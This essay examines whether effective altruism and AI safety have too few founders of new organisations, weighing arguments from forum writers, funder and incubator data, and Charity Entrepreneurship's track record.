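# Do effective altruism and AI safety produce too few founders?

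## What is the argument that these communities need more founders?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find out how to help others most with a given amount of money or time, and then do it. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research, policy, and field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into the field. The two communities overlap because many effective altruists are longtermists, people concerned chiefly with effects on the long-run future, and much of what longtermists do and fund is AI safety. Both communities argue mostly in public, on the websites EA Forum and LessWrong.

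A few funders pay for much of this work, so someone who wants to start a nonprofit in the field usually needs approval from one of them. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than all the other funders on the list combined, and was on course to give about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises other wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million.

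A founder is someone who starts an organisation, for profit or not, and is responsible for its direction, money and staff. For years, writers on the two forums have complained that too few of their fellow members become one. No single post contains the whole case. Pieced together from the main ones, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Useful work goes undone because existing organisations do not take on all the able people, or all the money, on offer.
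2. New organisations would do some of that work, and each of them needs a founder.
3. Founding is often a bad gamble for the person who does it, even where it is a good one for the community.
4. EA and AI safety make the gamble less attractive still, because their members avoid risk, defer to established views and give researchers the most status.
5. So the communities have fewer founders than they should, and ought to change what they fund, praise and support in order to get more.

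Most people who make this argument have a stake in it, as founders or as staff of programmes that train founders, and the main proponents disclose this. They also rely more on reasoning and personal impressions than on data, so the argument could be coherent even if founders aren't scarce.

### A bad bet for one person, a good one for many

An early form of the risk argument comes from Richard Ngo (2019), in *The career and the community*. Ngo, who worked in AI safety, liked the idea of "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. His worry was about the people inside the failures. A funder can lose money on most of its grants and still do well. Someone who has put a career into one of those grants has simply lost, and loses twice in a community that gives out status according to how much good people do. A job at an established EA organisation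 protects one's social position as well as one's income. (Founding was a side issue for Ngo. His main advice to recent graduates was to build skills, contacts and savings outside EA first.)

*EA is risk-constrained*, a short EA Forum post, argued that too few people in EA were willing to take risks. People who change careers to do good risk their reputation, their finances and their chance of having any impact, so many decline. That is sensible for each of them, but it hurts the group because fewer people pursue new initiatives and unpopular ideas. The post proposed insurance and pension funds for people in risky jobs, kinder norms about failure, and more mentoring and vetting, among other remedies. It excluded the major EA organisations from its criticism because they already seemed willing enough to take risks.

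In the comments, one reader thought that members should save some "runway" (money to live on) before trying anything risky. Another replied that this was too much to ask, because a truly risky project succeeds perhaps one time in ten and it takes about six months to find out whether it will.

With those figures, a founder who keeps trying needs ten attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.1), which takes five years. The chance that ten attempts in a row all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so roughly one such founder in three would still have no success after five years. If ten founders each try one project at the same time, the chance that all ten fail is also about 35%, but the community knows the result after six months. With thirty projects, the chance of at least one success rises from about 65% to about 96%.

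Pooling doesn't improve any project, and each success still takes five person-years on average. It helps by shifting the risk of failure from founders, who each have one career, to a funder that can spread it over ten grants. The commenter added a point from Open Philanthropy, that a commercial founder takes a financial risk for a chance at wealth, while a nonprofit founder without solid funding takes the risk without that chance. If that is right, paying founders properly and not holding an honest failure against them should attract people who are now deterred from founding.

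The calculation assumes that the projects are independent and that a failed project merely achieves nothing. But ten projects that rely on the same funder, or on the same mistaken theory of what would help, will tend to fail together, and critics of small new organisations dispute the second assumption. Some readers also doubted that the community should absorb the risk at all. One argued that if no EA organisation or donor will back a project, then nobody else believes in it, and the founder should keep it as a side project. That is reasonable where funders have looked carefully, but less so in cases like that of a researcher in the same thread, whose project might fail within three months or might run for years. The researcher would have to apply to a different funder at each stage, and was already being put off starting by the prospect.

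### Deference

Deferring means acting on the judgement of respected people or institutions instead of one's own. If the established organisations agreed that a project was worth doing, one of them might well be doing it already, so a founder often has to act against the consensus. Founders also lack the senior colleague who would supervise them in an ordinary job. A community whose members defer to a few respected people should therefore produce few founders.

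This is plausible, but forum writers assert it more often than they argue for it. The clearest attempt at an argument is Joey Savoie's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022). Savoie co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities, which also ran the piece on its blog. Most of the piece is about donations and choosing causes. Its main example is an experienced member who has found some good opportunities that professional grantmakers overlooked, but still gives her money to the standard funds because she assumes they know better.

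Savoie mentioned founding only in a reply to a critic, where he wrote that experienced people and older organisations had advised against founding both Charity Entrepreneurship and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose owners were then among EA's biggest donors. FTX collapsed five months later, amid fraud, so it now counts against his point, while Charity Entrepreneurship still supports it. Even without FTX, a list of ventures that succeeded against advice would be little evidence of how often the advice was right, because it leaves out the bad ideas that advisers stopped.

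Other readers questioned whether EA is unusually deferential. Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that effective altruists are just more open about deferring, though he too wanted them to do it less. Stefan Schubert thought that many of them defer too little. Another participant pointed out that deference need not favour existing organisations, since deferring means starting a project when respected people urge others to start them. On that view, any problem lies in what respected people recommend.

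A better argument appears further down the same discussion, in a comment by a user named Emrik that never mentions founders. Emrik argued that people who allocate resources should defer freely, but people who explore should deliberately look where others are not looking, because it only matters that somebody finds the answer, not who. Ten founders who all defer to the same few people will pick similar projects, so the chance of at least one success falls from the 65% calculated above towards the 10% of a single attempt.

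### From idle money to idle people

In 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists, tried to quantify the shortage. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, that there were some 7,400 active members, and that donors gave out only about 1% of the money each year. He called the gap a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with figures that he admitted were half invented. In his example, $50 billion yields $1 billion a year, and EA donors employ 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each. The salaries come to $225 million, which leaves $775 million a year with nobody to spend it.

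Todd thought there was a shortage of people who could turn money into work: researchers with ideas for big projects, leaders able to run them, and grantmakers able to judge them. He would typically have preferred one more good person in such a role to a new donor giving less than $3 million a year, and often to one giving less than $10 million.

A reader who came to EA as an entrepreneur said that some of his peers had left, or never joined, because they found the movement too intellectual and not focused enough on doing things. Todd agreed that its culture was plausibly "a bit biased against entrepreneurship". But he was wary of the word "entrepreneur" because it suggests a Silicon Valley type who tests many things fast. He had in mind someone who could found CSET, a Washington think tank on technology and security, which takes judgement and deep knowledge.

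*If you want there to be more great organisations* takes this doubt further. It argues that founders are few because few people both understand an important area deeply and have a vision for a project in it, and that schemes to make starting easier don't fix that shortage. This is a serious alternative to the risk and status explanations. If it is correct, removing the obstacles will mostly add founders who are not ready.

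A large part of Todd's $46 billion was the paper wealth of FTX's owners, which vanished in November 2022. The following September, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) made a different argument for more founders in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He saw a surplus of people, whereas Todd had seen a surplus of money. Hobbhahn had just started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and he warned readers that he was "certainly biased".

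He argued that AI safety organisations and training programmes were turning away many applicants who could do useful work, and that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb them. Independent research was no substitute, because it was lonely and insecure, and hardly anyone with a family or an established career would risk it. Trying new organisations would risk little, since most of their staff would otherwise have no job in the field, and if one failed, they could take their experience to another.

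Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for every available position. The low figure includes only people who could contribute within a month of being hired, while the high figure includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method, and based the guess on Apollo's own hiring round, the candidates he saw other organisations reject, and conversations with people who were hiring.

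Hobbhahn estimated that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme about 400,000. If alignment is about as hard, the field has to grow by a factor of 260 to 4,000, which he rounded to a thousand. The comparison is loose, since most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran plants, but his argument depends more on the deadline. If transformative AI is expected around 2040, the field has to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected it by 2033 or sooner and wanted the early growth to come fast, so he preferred tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold every four years but probably not every two. His case for new organisations therefore depends heavily on how soon he expected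 powerful AI to arrive.

Ben West, who had run a technology company before working in EA, said that most people able to found an organisation could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and he suspected they would do more good there. Hobbhahn replied that it depends. At the current pace of hiring, he thought, a founder could probably build a team faster than a manager inside an existing organisation. Some people also have a research agenda that no existing organisation wants. And if the field needs far more than a few hundred people, it needs new organisations as well as larger existing ones. He granted that founding was still the wrong move for many people, probably most.

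West questioned Hobbhahn's first point. The usual assumption is that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. At 10% a year, an organisation of 100 people adds ten and an organisation of ten adds one, so large organisations normally add far more people. West asked why AI safety would be different, and Hobbhahn did not answer in the thread.

West's objection is good but limited. If organisations of every size really do grow by the same percentage, ten organisations of ten people add as many staff as one organisation of a hundred, so how a given workforce is divided doesn't affect growth. A new organisation still helps if its first employees would otherwise have stayed outside the field, or if young organisations grow faster in percentage terms than old ones. Hobbhahn believed the first, but neither man offered data from AI safety on the second.

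Funding was also an obstacle. Ajeya Cotra, then responsible for Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, replied under Hobbhahn's post that she was the only person there who worked mainly on such grants. She added that new organisations often brought complications, particularly those with young founders, and that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start one than for funding the same person to retrain or take a PhD. Founders can't remove that kind of obstacle by being bolder. All of this describes the field in 2023. Coefficient Giving now has about 70 people working on AI safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and both the headcount and the surplus that Hobbhahn guessed at are out of date.

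### Status and growth

In November 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the AI safety research training programme MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field rewards researchers and prolific writers more than people who build organisations. By his account, researchers get more status, often more pay, and better access to offices and advisers. He thought careers advice reinforced this. The founders who appear on the 80,000 Hours podcast nearly always do a lot of research themselves, and the organisation's page on founding as a career seemed to him a stub. He wrote that funders had at times deliberately held back the growth of young organisations. He also mentioned an influential 2022 memo that warned that mass recruitment would dilute the field, though the leading AI companies went on to grow two- or threefold a year anyway.

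Kidd also suspected that temperament was part of the problem, because the people most alert to catastrophic risk tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, and such people rarely court investors or rush out a first product. Ngo had similarly argued in his 2022 essay *Three intuitions about effective altruism* that effective altruists habitually ask where the next unit of resources will do the most good, which suits comparing existing projects better than inventing large new ones. He saw the start-up world as a model because people there behave as though anyone can become a great entrepreneur by trying hard enough, but he conceded that entrepreneurs find out much faster whether they are succeeding.

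Kidd gives no figures for status or pay, and his examples complicate the claim. He lists eight successful founders in research-heavy roles, including Beth Barnes, Dan Hendrycks and Hobbhahn, none of whom is obscure. One critic in the comments asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders were actually the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps DeepMind. Those founders hardly lack standing either. Kidd replied with a list of mostly nonprofits. The premise looks strongest in a narrower form, that the field honours founders who also do research and gives less credit to those who, like Kidd, build training programmes, shared offices and incubators.

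His growth figures carry the urgency. On LessWrong he wrote that applications from would-be mentors at MATS were rising 1.5-fold a year, and applications from trainees faster still, while "deployed research talent" grew only 1.25-fold. The EA Forum copy has 2.2-fold for mentors and 1.8-fold for trainees, with the same 1.25. He wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. At 1.25 a year it grows about sixfold (1.25⁸ ≈ 6). Put beside Hobbhahn's figures, the rates compare like this:

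| Pace | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Kidd's figure for deployed talent | 1.25x | about 10 years |
| Low end of Kidd's goal | 1.33x | 8 years |
| High end of Kidd's goal | 1.78x | 4 years |
| Hobbhahn's limit for a handful of existing organisations | 1.78x | 4 years |
| Hobbhahn's preferred pace | 3.16x | 2 years |

The low end of Kidd's goal is close to the present rate, and the high end is the pace Hobbhahn thought existing organisations could reach without help. So these figures alone are not enough to conclude that a shortage of founders is limiting growth. Slow growth could equally come from a lack of money, mentors, or applicants good enough to hire, and we cannot tell which from rising applications to one programme. Kidd names founders and training programmes as the main constraints, but does not derive this from the figures.

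Kidd described the post as "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like, declared an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and credited ChatGPT as co-author. He has continued to make the argument since, including in a January 2026 podcast appearance that his list of talks gives as "Why AI Safety Needs Founders". MATS (2026) now advertises itself as training researchers and founders.

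The critic who had brought up Anthropic and OpenAI also sharpened West's objection. He wrote that anyone who only wants the field to be bigger can work for Anthropic or DeepMind, which will hire as many talented people as they can get, though he thought the results would often be bad. Kidd replied, without elaborating, that a great founder would do more for AI safety research by starting a new organisation or training programme than by joining a large one.

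## Is there evidence that founders are scarce?

Almost any field could use more good founders, so calling them scarce should mean more than that. If they are scarce, funders should have money and good ideas left over, and some organisations should have a design and an offer of funding but nobody willing to run them. Incubators, which help people start organisations (usually with training, co-founder matching and a first grant), should struggle to fill their places with strong candidates. The number of organisations founded each year doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how many there should be. A large number of applicants doesn't show that founders are plentiful, since most of the applicants may be unsuitable.

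Very little evidence of this kind exists, and the nearest thing to a direct test is more than five years old.

### A year spent looking for founders

From April 2020 to May 2021, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project tested ways to help longtermists start nonprofits, companies and smaller projects. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran it with $680,000 in grants from Open Philanthropy and spent about $300,000. It covered pandemics and community-building as well as AI, so it was not a test of AI safety alone.

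In June 2020 the team surveyed people who might found something. More than 250 replied, and word of mouth and 80,000 Hours supplied about 100 more names. Most respondents had some entrepreneurial leanings but no strong record in entrepreneurship or in longtermist work. Fewer than 25, under a tenth, had a strong record in both. The standard for longtermist experience wasn't especially demanding. One organiser explained that it meant roughly a year or two of work in a relevant field. The team had promoted the survey only moderately and suspected it had missed a lot of people. But 40 long interviews in early 2021, mostly with survey respondents, pointed to much the same conclusion.

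Survey respondents often said they lacked time or access to funding. Most interviewees said money was not holding them back, though some did not know how to reach funders without connections. More often, the interviewees lacked good advisers and a clear structure to work in.

In autumn 2020 the team ran a ten-week, part-time fellowship for ten people, who arrived without a fixed idea and spent about 16 hours a week looking for one. One dropped out. The other nine made up seven groups (two pairs and five people on their own), and each group could ask a panel of four funders for up to $100,000. Five groups applied. The panel rejected two and made offers to three:

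- Josh Jacobson accepted $53,000 for six months of research into practical ways of raising productivity and protecting life, such as cleaner air and preparation for earthquakes or nuclear war.
- A team that wanted to explore EA outreach, including through books, received an offer of $30,000 for three months. Its members were unlikely to take it, having chosen work that would do more for their careers.
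- The panel invited one person to apply for $16,000 towards a change of career instead of the venture that person had pitched. That person found a job.

Of the ten fellows, one became a funded founder, and he had a research grant rather than an organisation. One organiser said that the panel had over $300,000 set aside and did not treat money as a limit. The funders doubted whether the fellows could make their ideas work on their own, so they preferred short grants with frequent check-ins. The organisers later admitted to "blindspots" in their enthusiasm for the fellows. Staff and advisers spent about 1,300 hours supporting the fellows, who could have worked only about 1,600 hours themselves (ten people for ten weeks at 16 hours a week). Ten part-time weeks is a short trial, and the organisers said that they would almost certainly have tried a full-time version next.

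A matchmaking pilot in spring 2021 tried to find founders for existing project ideas. The team chose 15 ideas from a list and looked for a "patron" for each, a respected community member who would advise on it. It then approached 50 possible founders. About 45 answered, and 12 applied to run a project that someone else had thought of. The team found at least some promising candidates for every idea, even those that needed specialised experience.

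Yet a patron assessed candidates for only one of the 15 ideas. Some patrons lost enthusiasm. Other ideas needed more development, or more support than an incubator with an uncertain future could promise, so the failure was partly due to the project itself. Most of the ideas were first written up in anywhere from a sentence to a few paragraphs, and on inspection some needed a research project first or looked several years premature.

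The pilot struggled more to find workable ideas than willing founders. About a quarter of the people the team approached applied. Kidd disputes that ideas are short, arguing that many research agendas could absorb more people, and that if ideas really are short, the field should place more bets. But an agenda such as "AI control" (keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm) is far from a plan for an organisation, which is what the pilot lacked. The experts the team consulted could not name a project that obviously ought to come first, and most said it depended on who was available. That makes it hard to count ideas and founders separately, because someone who knows the area has to work an idea out before it is worth funding, and that person is often the natural founder.

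The project itself is the best example of funding that lacked a founder. Leung, Clifford and Kagan had spent less than half of the money Open Philanthropy had granted them when one left for a job that seemed more valuable, another chose graduate school, and the third did not want to continue alone. They attributed this mostly to personal circumstances, but acknowledged that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

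A commenter named An1lam objected that the team had set the wrong bar. Nick Bostrom had not founded a trial version of the Future of Humanity Institute before the real one, and as far as An1lam knew, neither had the founders of GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism done anything similar. Leung agreed that a field can grow without a stock of experienced founders, but said that few people could start something substantial straight away. Another reader added that Dropbox's founders could become the world's experts on online file storage just by working on it, whereas nobody becomes an expert in AI or biology that way.

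An1lam's list leaves out first-time founders who failed, but it still shows that "fewer than 25" counts people who already had the right CV. We can't infer from that count how many of the other 225 could have founded something after two years in a suitable job.

### What the field has learned since

The most thorough recent search for evidence is Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). In late April 2026, Zurek collected everything she could find on hiring and talent in AI safety from about the previous three years. She found no solid evidence of too few founders. Every post on the subject relied on anecdote or on reasoning from vague information, and she knew of no incubator that had published anything about a shortage of promising founders. She guessed that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, and that perhaps only a handful of these make a real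 difference. She suspected that the field could use more founders, but thought there might equally well be enough founders and too little infrastructure to support them.

Zurek had been in the field for four months, and she warned that she had relied heavily on material from Kidd, MATS and Coefficient Giving. If anything, that reliance should make her result more telling, because Kidd has as much reason as anyone to publish proof of a founder shortage, and she didn't find it in his writing either.

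A shortage of founders could also be hard to see. Zurek suggested that when an organisation can't find a new leader, one of its researchers may take over out of duty, so nobody outside sees a vacancy. She had heard of a few organisations that had struggled for a long time to hire a leader. Some potential founders may never apply to an incubator, because incubators and funders look for credibility, which people usually earn through research fellowships that filter out non-researchers. In a survey for the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in EA, respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for, though the result covers EA as a whole. Someone who can take over an existing organisation also wouldn't necessarily start one.

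In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported his impressions without counting answers. They complained of a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. Organisations that can't spare anyone to train new staff hire only people who need little supervision, so promising juniors aren't hired. Teichman did not measure the supply of founders. In the comments, though, MATS described most organisations as having one founder with a new research agenda, which everyone else helps carry out.

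If so, research organisations draw their founders from the same small group that every existing employer wants as supervisors, and each new organisation may take a mentor from an old one. Hobbhahn's answer in 2023 was that many capable mentors had full-time jobs at large AI companies, where they did little for newcomers, and that many fairly junior people would make decent mentors if someone let them try. Teichman's interviewees were more worried that quality suffers when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors. Neither Hobbhahn nor Teichman has figures on how founders' teams turn out.

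One piece of evidence against scarcity comes from MATS, which, according to Zurek, reports that 10% of those who took part before 2025 have founded an AI safety organisation. That is a high rate for a programme best known for training researchers, but the rate across the field must be lower. Zurek expected technical research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If a tenth of them became founders, in teams of three, that year's graduates would eventually start about 65 to 85 organisations, well above her guess for the whole field. MATS is unusually selective and prestigious, and its count may include very small ventures. Even so, the figure suggests that researchers with good training and connections are not especially reluctant to found organisations.

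### Are funders the constraint?

When Ajeya Cotra explained Open Philanthropy's higher bar for new organisations in 2023, she also described her workload. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and spent the first few months on applicants who had lost funding when FTX collapsed. She had no team yet, and had deliberately not invited open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. Open Philanthropy also had no settled policy on new research organisations, so each proposal needed fresh thought and took up more of her limited time.

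Smaller funders did not fill the gap. Linch, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in the same discussion of Hobbhahn's post that the fund would probably favour independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations, even if it doubled its donations. A founder in 2023 could therefore fail to get funding without anyone having examined the idea closely.

That is only part of the explanation. Peter Favaloro, who also made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving. But when he and his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to start. This is some evidence against the idea that funders were ignoring a queue of good founders. It is weaker than it looks, because few people will spend months preparing a proposal for a funder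 that isn't inviting any.

A small grant could sometimes get round the problem. Manifund gives selected individuals a budget to make grants as they see fit, and in August 2023 four of them, including Kidd, gave a research group called Timaeus its first $143,000. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund was raising money when it told this story, and the failures among such grants are harder to see. But the example does show that founders could start with much less money on something a large funder would eventually want.

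Coefficient Giving has since changed its approach. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after his first conversation with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff now consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think should exist.

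A team leader at Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that dozens of new projects needed starting, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors, and that no good application had arrived for many critical gaps. This is the closest anyone has come to reporting that there are money and ideas but nobody to take them up. But the team leader also wrote that headhunting founders had gone well so far, and was limited by the number of staff available to do it. The team had closed an open call for proposals to free up time, which left founders who hadn't been headhunted with one less way to seek funding.

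The post was a recruitment advertisement, which is a reason to stress the shortage of grantmakers. Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He could name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million, and the fund's temporary grantmakers gave away millions after a month or two of investigation. The team leader replied that such groups might already be waiting for a decision, might want money from other donors, or might have only less valuable uses for additional money. Searching for a founder also takes far more time than answering applications. The reply is fair, but it makes unspent money poor evidence that founders are scarce, since money can pile up because nobody has time to look for them.

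In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders, with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. Its grants start at $200,000, twice the maximum the 2020 fellows could request, and go up to more than $200 million. In the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving tells founders to budget for proper salaries because pay is "usually a solvable problem". For the people it selects, this funding removes much of the financial risk that is supposed to deter founders.

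### Wanting to found, being ready, and getting backed

A shortage of founders could mean that few people want to start organizations, that few are ready to, or that few get backing when they try.

There is little sign that people willing to be founders are rare. Besides the 250 survey responses and the 12 people who applied to run somebody else's idea, there is the response to a two-week co-founding programme in San Francisco, which keesbrinkmans described in December 2026 in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*. The first two days of recruiting brought only five sign-ups, three of them spam, but within days the programme had 30 participants and the organisers were turning people away. The praise for the participants' quality comes from an organiser. Everyone in these three groups had also volunteered or answered an approach, so the evidence doesn't cover people whom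 risk or low status had already discouraged. A bolder community might have even more willing people than these hundreds.

The case that few people are ready to be founders is stronger. The 2020 survey, the fellowship panel's doubts and Favaloro's search all support it, and Teichman's interviews suggest why it might be true. But funders decide what counts as ready, and most of them have preferred experience to potential. Coefficient Giving now looks especially to staff at the leading AI companies, who have the experience but would have to leave very good jobs.

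Lack of backing was a real obstacle in 2023, but it is a smaller one now for founders who appeal to Coefficient Giving. The funder still says staff time is its main constraint. It doesn't expect to answer every submission to Project Tailwind, and it says it doesn't know how much interest its first call for founders will attract. If it published how many people applied, how many met its bar and how many it had no time to assess, outsiders could begin to tell a shortage of founders from a shortage of grantmakers.

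## What have the incubators done, and with what results?

The incubator with the longest record is Charity Entrepreneurship, which Joey Savoie co-founded and has run since 2018. The organisation behind it adopted the name Ambitious Impact (AIM) in 2024. Most of its charities work on health and poverty in poorer countries or on farmed animals, and AIM has reserved the round starting in February 2027 for animal charities. Catalyze Impact, a comparable incubator for AI safety, began its first cohort in November 2024.

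### Choosing the idea before the founder

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project struggled to find ideas that were ready for a founder. Charity Entrepreneurship does that work before it recruits anyone:

1. **Research.** Staff start with a long list and cut it in stages. In the trustees' report for the year to March 2025, Charity Entrepreneurship (2025) describes one round that went from about 130 ideas on farmed animals to three, and another that went from about 240 on global health to four.
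2. **Selection.** Across its programmes AIM sifts thousands of applications, and each programme takes 10 to 20 people. Samantha Kagel, AIM's chief executive since December 2025, looks for persistence and a fixation on impact more than for credentials.
3. **Training.** For eight weeks, mostly online, participants do short projects together and learn to judge evidence, budget and raise money.
4. **Matching.** They try out several ideas and partners. Staff now try to bring out conflict early, because some charities have failed when their co-founders fell out.
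5. **Seed grant.** Participants write a proposal, staff comment on it, and a network of about thirty individual donors decides whether to pay. About 85% of participants get money for their first year.

The later steps and the 85% come from Kagel's interview in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026). She also said that about a quarter of the new organisations depart from the staff's plan, for instance by changing how the project is supposed to work or by starting with three founders. Grants can be as large as $200,000. Charity Entrepreneurship reported that four charities raised $696,000 in the December 2025 round, or about $174,000 each.

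Savoie gave the incubator's view in *The current limiting factor for new charities* (2024). He wrote that for four or five years the main constraint had been people, specifically "the fairly rare founder profile that we look for". By March 2024 he thought it was early funding. Applications had become stronger and more numerous, AIM had founded eight charities in 2023, up from about five in each of the two previous years, and donors had less to give after FTX collapsed. He estimated that a charity costs about $150,000 to start and $150,000 to seed, and may then need $300,000 a year for three more years, which few donors provide.

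Savoie's testimony is more direct than anything Weronika Zurek found for AI safety, though it concerns other causes and he is the incubator's own chief executive. When a reader pressed him, he said that a lack of money had not led AIM to turn away founders who met its criteria, but that staff were spending their time differently. He guessed that applicants had improved because AIM was better known, its earlier talks were having an effect, and it had recruited outside EA. If he is right, ordinary recruitment can ease a shortage of founders within a few years, even if a community's attitude to risk doesn't change first.

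Savoie doesn't think the supply is large, however. In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, he guessed that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a nonprofit, and that going from 30 founders a year to 50 might raise total impact by only 20%, even if the extra 20 were as good as the weaker 20 of the original 30. That implies that the top ten produce 80% of the original group's impact and the other twenty produce 20%, so a top founder has about eight times the impact of one of the others. He reported that AIM's selection scores correlated at about 0.7 with how charities were doing two years later. If that holds up (he gave no sample size), AIM can predict fairly well who will succeed, and an incubator gains much more from finding a few exceptional people than from adding places.

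### How Charity Entrepreneurship's charities have done

AIM says it has launched over 50 charities. Coefficient Giving's interview gives "over 50" as both the number launched and the number still active, but Kagel says about 25% close within two years. If so, probably closer to 40 are still running.

The best-known summary of results is Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023), which covered the incubator's first 23 charities. Staff estimated that 40% matched or beat the strongest charities in their fields, such as those that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. Another 40% were in a "steady state", and 20% had closed or might close. The "steady state" group is hard to interpret because it combines charities doing some good, those with unclear results, and every charity in its first year.

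Several readers thought this was implausibly good. One reader would have expected about 5% to reach the top category, and asked whether the reasoning was circular, since an incubator that picks ideas it considers excellent will tend to rate the resulting charities as excellent. Another pointed out that the charities were young and small, and that the post was also an advertisement for the next round. Savoie agreed that circularity was a concern and said the best answer was for outsiders to judge the charities. He defended the 40% by saying that charities face weaker competition than companies and that his standard for size was low. He would count a charity as a success if it spent $1 million a year twice as effectively as GiveWell's best, whereas a commercial start-up incubator would consider a company that small insignificant.

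By March 2025 nine of the charities, almost 20% of those launched, had received money from GiveWell, including $7.5 million for five of them in the preceding year. One was Fortify Health, which adds iron and vitamins to flour in India and, Charity Entrepreneurship says, has received more than $10 million. Another evaluator, Founders Pledge, estimated that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) prevents a child's exposure to lead for about $1. GiveWell's grants are good evidence of quality, because GiveWell had no reason to flatter AIM and could have spent the money elsewhere. But they don't confirm the 40% figure. The true share of excellent charities could be below 20%, because a grant is a lower bar than a place among GiveWell's top charities, or above it, because GiveWell doesn't fund animal charities.

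The incubator as a whole has had less scrutiny. EA Funds knew of no direct outside evaluation when it wrote *Charity Entrepreneurship Incubated Charities*, by which time AIM had launched about 30 charities. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, describes a method it designed for estimating the charities' cost-effectiveness in *Optimizing Cost-Effectiveness for Impact-Driven Charities*, but the method itself isn't evidence of how cost-effective they are. Coefficient Giving's interview isn't independent either, because Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, supplied about 45% of AIM's income in the year to March 2025.

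More charities are closing than staff expected in 2023, when they estimated that one in five would eventually shut. Kagel thinks an even higher rate could be useful, because charities with mediocre results use staff and money that others need. Her example of a good closure is the Maternal Health Initiative. Many published studies supported its idea, but after collecting its own data, the charity found that those studies had measured the wrong outcomes.

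Individual charities can be checked in the same way. In 2023 the team at Kaya Guides, which treats depression in India through WhatsApp, thought it could be 45 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, at a marginal cost as low as $3.93 per person. Two years later, the charity was spending about $140 per person, according to updates that Ambitious Impact published. It described itself as "0.7× more cost-effective" than cash, but its other figures imply that it was only 0.7 times *as* cost-effective. It was producing 6 units of wellbeing per $1,000, and its target of 45 would make it about five times as cost-effective as cash. The early projections didn't predict the charity's first results, but the 2023 figure assumed a much larger programme and Kaya Guides still plans to reduce its costs, so it hasn't failed.

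The newest charities' projections deserve the same caution. First Embrace, from the December 2025 round, plans to provide "kangaroo care" (skin-to-skin contact and breastfeeding for very small babies) to 600 newborns in Nigeria in its first year, and projects that this will save 156 lives. Kagel puts the reduction in deaths at about 30%, and First Embrace thinks that up to 30% of such babies may die. Treating 600 would then save about 54 (600 × 0.3 × 0.3). The charity instead describes a 33% higher chance of *survival*, which is a much bigger effect and would save about 140. Unless the projection includes babies beyond the 600, it looks nearly three times too high. Still, hospitals can count survivors, so First Embrace should know within a year or two whether it was wrong.

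### Catalyze Impact

Catalyze Impact sought funding on Manifund in 2023, arguing, much as Marius Hobbhahn was, that AI safety had too few jobs for its able researchers. It proposed a three-month programme for up to 20 people, with one month online and two in London. Half would be researchers with an idea for an organisation and half would be entrepreneurs or experienced project managers who could help them build it. A panel of experts would assess the research ideas, and donors would hear pitches at the end.

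The full version would have cost $635,000. Ryan Kidd, an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, gave it about $15,000 to cover three months' costs. He saw many MATS trainees who wanted to found something but lacked business experience and suitable partners. He recommended a small trial first because two of the three team members had little experience of founding or growing organisations, none had much experience of judging AI safety grants, and there might not be enough senior researchers to start many viable groups. Savoie raises a similar problem when he advises would-be incubators, first asking them how many successful projects they have founded.

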